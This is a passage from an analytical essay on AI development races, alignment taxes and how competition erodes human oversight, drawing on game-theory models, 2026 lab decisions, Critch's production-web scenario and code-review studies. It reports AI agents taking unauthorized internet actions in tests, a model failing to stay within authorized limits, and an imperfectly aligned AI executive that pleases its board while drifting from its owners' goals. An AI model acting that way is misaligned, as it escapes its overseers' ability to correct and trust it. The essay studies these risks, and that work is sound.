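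In this model, information about rivals makes restraint easier to sustain, the reverse of the 2013 result. If firms can hide their newest systems, one that breaks its restraint can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3, restraint survives only if firms can hide a system for no more than about 0.2 units of time. In that time, a firm racing against a paused rival would raise its profit by about half. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model that learns its rival is close can only cut corners, whereas a firm here can threaten to race, which may deter its rival from racing. Since real developers watch each other for years, the newer result is probably the better guide, at least while no single release decides the outcome.

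*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether danger restrains developers. If a catastrophe would hurt both developers equally, whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when each compares going first with going second, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh depends on whether a developer can lower the danger by holding back. It can if it is the one advancing the frontier, but not if its rival is about to release an equally dangerous system anyway.

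Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much a race speeds up AI development. He modeled the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumed that three racing labs would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, based on an example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the model, a common rule setting the share of computing power that every lab spends on making AI more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Because the starting figures are assumptions, these results are only illustrations.

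Labs in Gan's model hurry mainly to win the prize for arriving first. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. With no such prize, a lab that cared only about earning its profits sooner, and ignored the danger to other labs, would accept the delay for a reduction as small as 0.0075. More labs make each one race harder, as in most cases of the 2013 model.

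Gan also found that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the world gets only part of the benefit.

### Whether cheaper alignment eases a race

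In the 2013 model, an alignment method that slows a team down less always helps. If complete safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of one, the effect on the race is the same as doubling μ. For five teams with μ = 1, enmity e = 1 and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 80% to 60%. If complete safety lowers the score by only a fifth of a point, all five teams choose it. A lower alignment tax can therefore reduce the risk, as fewer teams or less enmity can.

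In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a new method can help or hurt, depending on what it improves. At a risk of 0.7, firms might be keeping pace with safety. If the method only makes it half as dangerous to run ahead of the threshold, the risk falls to 0.35, below the lower cutoff, and restraint breaks down. Firms that could have stayed at the threshold without any risk now race, and if they race forever, a disaster eventually becomes practically certain. If the method instead speeds up safety research, raising g from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6. The risk of 0.7 is then above both, and only restraint is stable.

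A partial method that makes dangerous systems somewhat less dangerous could therefore intensify a race, while one that lets safety research keep up would ease it. Researchers can't always tell in advance which kind they are developing. The firms in the model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Firms that cared about everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

Gan's results suggest that more safety work alone would not be enough. In his scenario, labs use 5% of their computing power for safety. Requiring all of them to use 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, a much smaller drop than the common rule on speed achieves.

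A race also makes it harder to find an alignment method. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes development as safe only while systems stay within the range of capability their developer knows how to handle. Safety research extends that range, but racing leaves less time for it at each level of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would probably divert resources from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

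### Whether alignment progress brings deployment forward

Critch has a different reason for doubting that alignment progress makes the world safer. In 2020, he told Christiano that reliability so dominates decisions about releasing technology that one could roughly treat it as the only factor. He concluded that progress in out-of-distribution robustness, a system's ability to keep working in situations unlike its training, will mostly be used to deploy more AI technologies more quickly. He thought such research mostly brings the release date forward and leaves the system no more reliable on the day of release. He did not think people should fear the research, but he thought it contributes little directly to humanity's long-term prospects.

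Suppose a company will release an AI manager once it makes the right decision 99% of the time. If researchers reach 99% six months early, the company releases it six months early, with the same 1% error rate. Everyone else then has six months less to prepare.

Christiano objected in 2021 that this is contradicted by Critch's story of competing automated companies, in which people adopt less reliably aligned systems because those systems can do more, even though this eventually harms the owners too. If so, reliability can't be the only factor, and better alignment methods would improve the systems people actually release. Critch answered that he meant a threshold, and that he expected companies to stop at "reliable enough to give our owners an advantage", well short of what humanity needs to survive. He agreed that, for a given release date, having better alignment technology on that date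 is good. They left the question of timing open, partly because, as Critch pointed out, companies keep much of the evidence confidential.

The dispute between Christiano and Critch depends on whether a company's reliability threshold or its release date is fixed. Alignment progress lets a company release sooner if it is waiting to reach a threshold, but makes the system more reliable at release if a rival's launch forces the date. A race pushes companies toward the second case, so the 2013 model, though pessimistic, supports Christiano more than Critch. Even in the first case, an earlier release is mainly a problem if the threshold is too low, because releasing a safe system sooner does little harm.

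### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more powerful models, and dropped its pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the 2013 model, in which a team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

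One apparent exception may also fit the race model. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev. The race model predicts that a leader will use its lead in this way.

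In July, employees of AI firms signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh say more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. On 12 September, Amodei made a similar case in "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

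This is consistent with the race model, in which teams would also prefer that everyone took more care and would give up little by saying so. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration at the time. A better test of the model is whether any developer slows down before its rivals do.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet. Later in September, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to the Wall Street Journal, had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

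The 2013 model doesn't predict these decisions, but it leaves out failures smaller than a general disaster. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to stop agents that break into other people's computers. OpenAI's decision looks more like Critch's reliability threshold, since OpenAI would presumably have released the model sooner if it had had a better way to keep the model within its limits.

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab gains as much as before from going faster, but the audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work.

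Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is the hardest case for the race model. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He called six weeks substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

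Anthropic's delay was costly and came without a matching promise from rivals, so it seems to count against the model. It would still fit if Anthropic believed it was at least six weeks ahead, but outsiders can't tell whether it did, and they can't easily check the delay either. The techtrenches.dev post notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that its products kept arriving, including two new models on 9 November. The post accepts that the company probably did move something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Smaller-scale research also continued. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the delay is short compared with the 51 months that separate racing from the common rule in Gan's scenario.

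The delay is also a threshold rule of the kind Critch described, since Anthropic has said it will not start training until it is satisfied with its alignment and security work, even if that means waiting longer. Progress on alignment will therefore make the next model come sooner. But the company also says it raised its standard first, whereas Critch's argument assumes a fixed and rather low threshold.

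Amodei's legislative proposals show that he doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies, which would reduce the secrecy that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

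A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits on how far AI may surpass people. UA.News reported that OpenAI's researchers wanted common safety rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. It also reported that competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. So companies that want to slow down together may need a government's permission.

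Such a law would not bind China. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he opposes a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This concern corresponds to a high value of e in the 2013 model. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement is serious. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

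## How competition can erode human oversight

Races between developers affect how carefully they build AI systems. After release, the companies and governments that use the systems also compete, which may push them to supervise the systems less. Critch thinks people could lose control of the world this way even if no human or machine set out to take it.

### The production web

His story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* runs as follows:

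1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Software firms use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, workflow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they trade more and more with each other. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities eventually form a network, the production web, that can run without any input from outside companies.
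4. One of them builds an engineering assistant, which improves the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace almost all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and pay each other in digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would need to follow what is happening.
6. Worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Nobody can prove harm in court, because competition law mostly asks whether consumers are worse off.
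7. People eventually agree that the companies are working against human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
8. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

At most of these steps, someone makes a sensible business decision, and customers benefit for most of the story. Critch tells four versions of the story with different details.

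| Version | What is different |
|---|---|
| Management first | The version above |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers before it replaces managers |
| Banks adapt | Banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance |
| Fast | Automated organizations that trade in a digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and they win people over with free houses |

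All four end the same way. Critch calls their common pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to play out regardless of who carries out which steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up. The person in front may change several times, but the group still ends up at the restaurant. Someone trying to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

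Competition sustains the production web. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and if a government closes one automated company, another takes over its customers. Critch therefore suspects that fixing particular companies or AI systems might be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. He doesn't think every process that persists in this way is harmful. Organizations with very good safety records in dangerous work, for example, have routines that survive changes of staff.

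The four versions illustrate the idea, but they can't show that real economies behave this way, because Critch chose how each one ends. The third comes closest to an argument, since it explains why a sensible countermeasure, better reporting to regulators, might fail. But that failure depends on countries competing to attract the companies and never agreeing on common rules.

Critch's shorter story about war shows that a person can be present without providing much oversight. Two countries each build an AI system that watches for an attack by the other. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, it reports to human officers who have public orders to retaliate if it detects an attack. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. The officers could have refused to retaliate, but they had orders to treat the system's report as fact.

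### Why boards would stop checking

The production web scenario has a gap between steps 4 and 6. The companies have boards to look after their owners' interests, and Christiano asked in the comments why those boards would lose control if the AI systems were aligned with them. An aligned company would also automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If food became scarce, it would work as hard to secure food as other companies worked to secure electricity. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to its board where things were heading.

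Critch argued that a company's board would itself tell its automated chief executive to check in less. At first, the chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct any decisions that don't reflect what they want. But these check-ins take time, and if a supplier offers a contract that expires in an hour, a rival that doesn't have to wait for a board meeting will get it. The board therefore tells the chief executive to make more and more decisions by itself, even if it warns that those decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to restore their check-ins, but none restores its own, and competition law may prevent them from agreeing to do so together.

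This has the same structure as the case of the two farms that drained a shared reservoir. Each board does better without check-ins whatever the other boards do, but when they all drop them, they all end up worse off. The chief executive did not disobey, and by the usual standards of employment it behaved rather well, since it gave a warning and then followed instructions.

But the mechanism explains only why the check-ins stop, not why the company then works against its owners. An owner who leaves her business to an honest manager during a long voyage may come back to some odd decisions, but she will probably still own the business. For Critch's story to end badly, something else has to go wrong while nobody is checking.

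Critch thinks the AI chief executive was never perfectly aligned. It was aligned well enough to keep the board content under the competitive conditions of the time, and small differences built up once the directors stopped correcting them. Christiano replied that this was plainly misalignment. He wrote that a system that keeps him satisfied with each decision while drifting "further and further" from what he wants is a standard example of what alignment research is trying to prevent. He added that he would expect exactly this if the world had made no progress on alignment and had put existing machine-learning systems in charge of companies.

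### How much of the dispute is verbal

Part of the disagreement concerns the word "aligned". Critch objected that Christiano was using it as a yes-or-no property, while Critch meant a quantity that can be higher or lower. He thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, because 0.9999 to the millionth power is almost zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), not 1.

The implications of this arithmetic depend on the kind of error. If an automated company makes a million decisions and each has a 0.01% chance of being badly wrong, it makes about a hundred bad decisions. That may be tolerable if each loses a little money, but not if any of them could be fatal. The multiplication also applies if errors compound, so that each decision starts from the slightly wrong position the previous one left.

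In the compounding version, suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of the company's remaining alignment, and each weekly board meeting restores alignment completely. If the company makes 1,000 decisions between meetings, its alignment never falls below about 90% (0.9999^1,000). If its software becomes ten times faster and the board still meets weekly, alignment falls to about 37% by the end of each week (0.9999^10,000). Faster software can therefore weaken oversight a great deal even if the board meets as often as before.

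A nearly aligned system might notice and correct its own mistakes, as a careful employee does, so that small faults shrink over time rather than compound. Critch doubted this. He thought that few starting points would lead to self-correction, and that what counts as a fault depends partly on how other people bargain. Neither man offered evidence about whether errors more typically shrink or compound.

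Christiano and Critch nearly agreed on terminology. Christiano said he was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and Critch said he would accept "misaligned" where he would have written "imperfectly aligned". Critch then restated his claim that the production web as a whole is misaligned with humanity, while each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running. On this account, the failure comes from setting the standard for "well enough" too low, much as in his argument that companies release a system once it is reliable enough for their own purposes.

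Christiano and Critch still disagree about what systems do when nobody is checking them. Christiano thinks the companies in the story could do something much better for their owners, know this, and don't care, so the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned. Critch thinks each system may be making the best move open to its owner, given what rival companies are doing, and that the combination of these moves causes the damage. Both can be partly right. Competition can explain why owners hand over so much power to systems they haven't checked properly, and imperfect alignment can explain why this ends in disaster rather than just some waste.

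Another participant in the discussion suggested that the dispute depends on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system must have been only slightly misaligned, and Critch's emphasis on competition makes sense. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort that training took, the system had a serious fault from the start. This participant guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

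Christiano's argument has a gap, because a company can serve its shareholders' financial interests and still harm them. As another commenter noted, a shareholder may live in a town that the company pollutes to raise its share price. She may also be a customer it exploits, or own shares in a rival it drives out of business. A system that faithfully maximizes the share price would do all this, while one that understood what she wanted overall would not. Boards usually give their executives the simpler goal of raising the share price.

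### How quickly careful owners would lose ground

Critch's mechanism requires companies without human values to outgrow the others. Christiano thinks they would do so very slowly. Looking after people uses resources that an owner could have reinvested, but in a rich economy it uses only a small share of them. In his example, the average owner saves 99% of income and Christiano saves 95%. He said his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

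The loss is actually smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to savings. Let s be an owner's savings rate. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold,

final share ÷ starting share = 10,000^(s/0.99 − 1)

With s = 0.95, the exponent is about −0.04 and the result is about 0.69. An owner with 1% of the world's wealth would still have 0.69% of it and be about 6,900 times richer than before.

| Savings rate | Owner's wealth grows by a factor of | Share compared with the start |
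|---|---|---|
| 99% (average) | 10,000 | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 91.5% | 5,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 105 | 1% |
| 25% | 10 | 0.1% |

The correction helps Christiano's case, but the lower rows show how much it depends on the owner saving nearly everything. He put the present global savings rate at about 25%. People who kept saving at that rate while everyone else saved 99% would end up ten times richer but own almost none of the world. They could live very well on cheap manufactured goods. But if the price of land rose as fast as the whole economy, they could afford only a thousandth as much land as before.

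The example also assumes that everyone earns the same return on savings, but the check-ins Critch describes could lower a company's return. Suppose a careful company reinvests as much as its rivals but grows 10% more slowly because it waits for its board. By the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, its share has fallen to 10,000^(−0.1), or about 40%, of what it was. If waiting halves its growth rate, it keeps only about 1% of its original share. So Christiano's figures show that keeping people fed takes few resources, but not that the same is true of keeping them in charge.

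At 3% annual growth, the economy takes about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold, but if it doubles every year, it takes a little over 13. In the second case, a loss that seems slow relative to economic growth could happen in little more than a decade.

Christiano himself noted that the calculation leaves out taxes, expropriation and war. He said that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the example does, and that wars have typically taken wealth much faster than a gap in savings rates would. In his view, people worried about competition should therefore concentrate on treaties to prevent a war between blocs with different savings rates, or a scramble for property in space. Someone in Critch's position could find the same point alarming, because a group that has lost a third of its share may also be less able to defend what is left.

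Christiano repeatedly asked what advantage companies without human values would have, since people who want humanity to flourish can also invest for the future. Critch answered that the easiest way for those people to invest would be to buy or copy the most ruthless companies, which would then become more common and cooperate with one another. Christiano didn't see why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese rivals would lose money and the market would select against it. He asked for a concrete example, and Critch said he would try to clear up the confusion in a later essay. Christiano's argument was stronger on this point. The slower growth of companies that wait for human approval seems a more promising answer to his question than cooperation among ruthless companies.

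### Gradual disempowerment

In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that people would gradually give up control until they died out. He said this was lower than his estimate three years earlier because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers and governments were pressing for regulation. By 2024 he was much more pessimistic. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes him as giving an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control of the Earth to AI and dies out, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Such large changes within a few years suggest that his estimates reflect a strong impression rather than a measurement.

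Kulveit and colleagues develop the most detailed version of the argument. They start by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, and also simply by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the second kind of influence matters more than most people realize, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

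| System | How people influence it deliberately | Why it needs people | How AI could end the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choice of products | Workers produce the goods and spend their wages on them | AI does the work, so wages and household spending shrink |
| Culture | Education, criticism, moderation | Ideas spread only through human minds | AI systems create ideas and pass them to each other |
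| State | Elections, protest | Citizens pay taxes and staff the army, police and offices | Governments tax AI profits and automate their security forces |

In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. Both shares could fall if AI does most of the work. Governments that rely on oil revenue don't need their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from governments that rely on taxes from AI companies.

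*Gradual Disempowerment* generalises Critch's mechanism. It argues that companies that keep strict human oversight would be at a serious disadvantage against those that give it up, and might become uncompetitive. Countries that rely on people for defence or administration would face the same pressure. Attempts to protect people in one area can also weaken them in another. For example, government support for citizens who no longer earn wages makes them better off, but it gives the government economic power over them when they have none over it.

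The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder, people are comfortable but have little say, like the 25% savers in the example above. In the more severe, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues think that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to prevent either. This contradicts one of the four readings of "prerequisite".

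That sentence may be weaker evidence than it seems, because it is about alignment with designers, and an AI system that does what its designer intended might still serve the customer badly. Christiano's question was about systems aligned with whoever they act for. A worker whose AI adviser was aligned with her would hear about the danger early and could vote, organize or invest accordingly. The paper's remedies include AI delegates that represent people's interests, so its view is closer to Christiano's than the quotation suggests. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the 2021 discussion, went further and argued that aligned advisers would lead governments to act in time.

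Ownership might also protect people, since someone who loses their wages can still live on shares. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's essay on the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports a loss of relative power, but gives much less support to the severe outcome, because most of the aristocrats still lived comfortably.

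*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because advanced chips need stable trade, working courts and thousands of specialized suppliers, so a society that was slowly breaking down might stop producing better AI before people had lost their influence. The scenario requires the institutions that serve people to decay while the institutions that build AI keep working. That is possible, since an economy can neglect schools while maintaining power stations, but Kulveit and colleagues would need to show why the decay would spare the institutions that build AI.

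Political representation also depends less on being economically needed than the paper implies. Pensioners no longer work, but they are among the most powerful groups of voters in many democracies. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, though it already was one when it found the oil. These cases suggest that established institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, perhaps long enough to adapt. They don't refute the argument, because pensioners have working relatives and Norway still taxes its citizens.

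Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also propose limits on AI's role in critical decisions, stronger democratic procedures, and research on aligning whole societies, which they call "ecosystem alignment". They expect the limits to work only for a while, because every limit gives up some profit, which gives somebody a reason to evade it, and because a country that accepts limits may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

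### Evidence from code review

Software companies offer a small test of what happens to oversight when AI output grows faster than people can check it. Programmers usually submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one medium-sized company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year using AI. It uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

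The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes, and the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%.

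The percentages hide a difference between what people did and what they missed. For every 100 changes before the growth, there were about 310 after it, which gives roughly these numbers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were doing more careful reviewing than before, but about nine times as many changes were going through with no human review. The company kept up with the volume by letting more work skip it, without deciding to trust AI with everything. Changes that got a careful review still took longer than before the target. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours earlier.

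The company measured success by merged changes per engineer, which captured the faster output but none of this. Critch's boards are in a similar position, because the numbers they watch look good while oversight weakens. The reviewers who approve without comment also roughly resemble the officers in his war story, though a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

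The share of changes that the company had to reverse stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to submit a repair in the next two weeks, after allowing for how busy they were. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss hidden defects, serious incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, so the company may have lost little by dropping it.

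The study also covers only one company, which was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of it, and nobody assigned AI tools at random. The review figures describe a trend but don't isolate its cause. The pressure came from an internal target, so the study shows how people respond to volume, not how rivals force each other to drop checks. A faulty change to customer-support software is also much easier to undo than a chief executive's decision to sell a factory.

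Other studies have found mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, as they had in early 2024. The typical rate for changes with traceable AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the study weighted results by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for most of it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before AI agents were in use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes research in which many AI-written changes received no review. It also summarizes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. So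 people don't always check AI-written code less carefully, and they may look harder at the changes they do review.

Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the volume of code to review leads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Many used AI to help with reviews, but those who did were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. At least one company, StrongDM, has gone further and made skipping human review a written rule. Its instructions to its AI agents state that people must not review the code. Critch expected boards to make this kind of decision gradually, one meeting at a time.

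## Could aligned systems solve the coordination problems themselves?

Conflict, races and weaker oversight can do great harm even if people know how to align a single system. Someone who accepts this can still want alignment to come first in time, because aligned systems could then help with the other problems. A capable assistant on its owner's side could draft treaties, check whether other parties kept their promises, and warn of trouble. Such assistants might soon study cooperation between AI systems much faster and better than people do today.

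The possibility that aligned systems could solve the coordination problems themselves is probably the best reason for putting alignment first. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, and Carl Shulman each made a version of this argument in the online discussion of Critch's 2021 essay.

### Delegating the design work

Kosoy accepted that faithful systems with different owners might get stuck in outcomes that are bad for all of them, as the two farms did when both drained their reservoir. But she argued that once people can align one system with one owner, they can ask that system to design cooperative AI, even if it isn't cooperative itself. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

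The farms, which earned 3 each if both saved water and 1 each if both pumped, show why a small chance can be enough. Suppose A's agent rewrites itself to save only if it can verify that B's agent has made the same change. If the chance that B's agent has done so is q, farm A can expect

3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

An agent that doesn't rewrite itself earns 1, so rewriting is worthwhile for any q above zero. This result depends on reliable verification. If one in ten unchanged agents could pass for a changed one, A's agent would sometimes save alone, and an unchanged agent would sometimes profit from the same mistake. Rewriting would then be worthwhile only if q were above about 6%. If half of the unchanged agents could pass, it would never be worthwhile.

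Kosoy thought it plausible but not certain that cooperation reduces to aligning single systems, and she wanted more research on the question. She also suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start, because otherwise unaligned systems might already be in use and competing with them.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Stefan Torges argues that catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems is a separate danger that alignment doesn't sufficiently address, and that people can't safely leave the systems to solve it. He expects developers to be better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that succeed them. One possible reason is that an agent that plans far ahead may see an advantage in committing early to a threat it can't withdraw. Developers could build separate but compatible systems, or a single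 joint one. Torges thinks the joint system would be better for the world, though developers have some reasons to prefer their own.

Torges had in mind the bargaining failures that Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, had described. These failures don't require disloyalty or greed. Suppose two countries' AI negotiators are dividing the gains from a treaty. Each country can gain up to 10 points. The first 5 points for country A cost country B nothing, and each further point for A costs B 2 points. Game theorists have proposed several rules for a fair deal, and two of the best known disagree here:

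| Rule | What it recommends | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The same fraction for each side of the most it could have gained | 6.7 | 6.7 |

If A's negotiator insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and B's insists on the Nash deal, they demand 6.7 and 10 respectively, and no treaty can provide both. If neither gives way, both countries get nothing, even though both negotiators are loyal and each can defend its demand as fair.

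In *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, Clifton suggests that agents could commit in advance to first agreeing with any new bargaining partner on a model of the situation, and then applying a rule such as one of these two. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this might be reasonable, but he wanted a stronger reason to believe it was safe because several commitments had seemed good to him before and turned out to be dangerous.

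Hubinger was more hopeful in another exchange with Clifton. He said that if the systems are aligned, people with AI assistants will be bargaining with other people. He expects this to go much better than bargaining with misaligned AI, because people are less likely to carry out crazy threats. This supports doing alignment first even if AI isn't brilliant at diplomacy, provided human leaders are fairly cautious about threats, as most have been since 1945.

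### Advisers who warn their governments

In Shulman's version, the systems only have to tell their governments the truth, not invent new forms of cooperation. If alignment works well enough that a government's own AI won't blatantly lie to it about an approaching disaster, the AI will explain that a war or an unregulated haven for AI companies could kill everyone, including the country's leaders. Inside each country, AI advisers would help the government notice and stop any attempt by a company or its products to overthrow it.

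He thought only a handful of powers would have to agree internationally. He put the combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Together that is about 42% of world output, and he said AI and computing were more concentrated still. Such powers are few enough to bargain with each other, and they could give up a lot for safety and still stay ahead of everyone else. They already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than the risk of human extinction.

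Shulman concluded, without giving a calculation, that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would "eliminate a supermajority of the risk". He meant methods that produce an AI that tries to help its owner and doesn't lie to or murder them. He considered separately whether the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks despite having aligned advisers, and thought they might but probably wouldn't. Even if he is right, the remaining risk could be large. If the total risk of humanity ending were 20% and alignment removed three-quarters of it, 5% would be left.

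Governments don't always act on good advice. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares the advisers to the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, which give an authoritative account of the dangers of climate change but haven't led governments to do enough. It adds, following Kulveit and colleagues, that AI could make change harder by giving interested parties new ways to influence public opinion.

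Shulman had anticipated the comparison, and expected leaders to behave as they do about nuclear war, which would kill them too, rather than as they do about climate change, where much of the damage falls on other people and later generations. Another participant saw the world's many nuclear near misses, none of which led to nuclear war, as a sign of some strong pressure away from the worst outcome. Luck could also explain this, because if one of them had led to a general nuclear war, there might be nobody left to discuss it.

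Shulman's argument is much stronger when leaders can see that they themselves will soon die. Critch described a more gradual danger. Two countries have cultures that both want to preserve human values, but a subculture that cares more about efficiency develops in one of them, too subtly for either side's leaders to call a meeting about it. The subculture makes its country more productive, and by the time the other country feels threatened, the first country's leaders have lost the power to suppress it. The second country then lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. An honest adviser could point out the trend at any stage, but in the early years the warning would be more like a climate report than news of incoming missiles.

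### A war that moves too quickly

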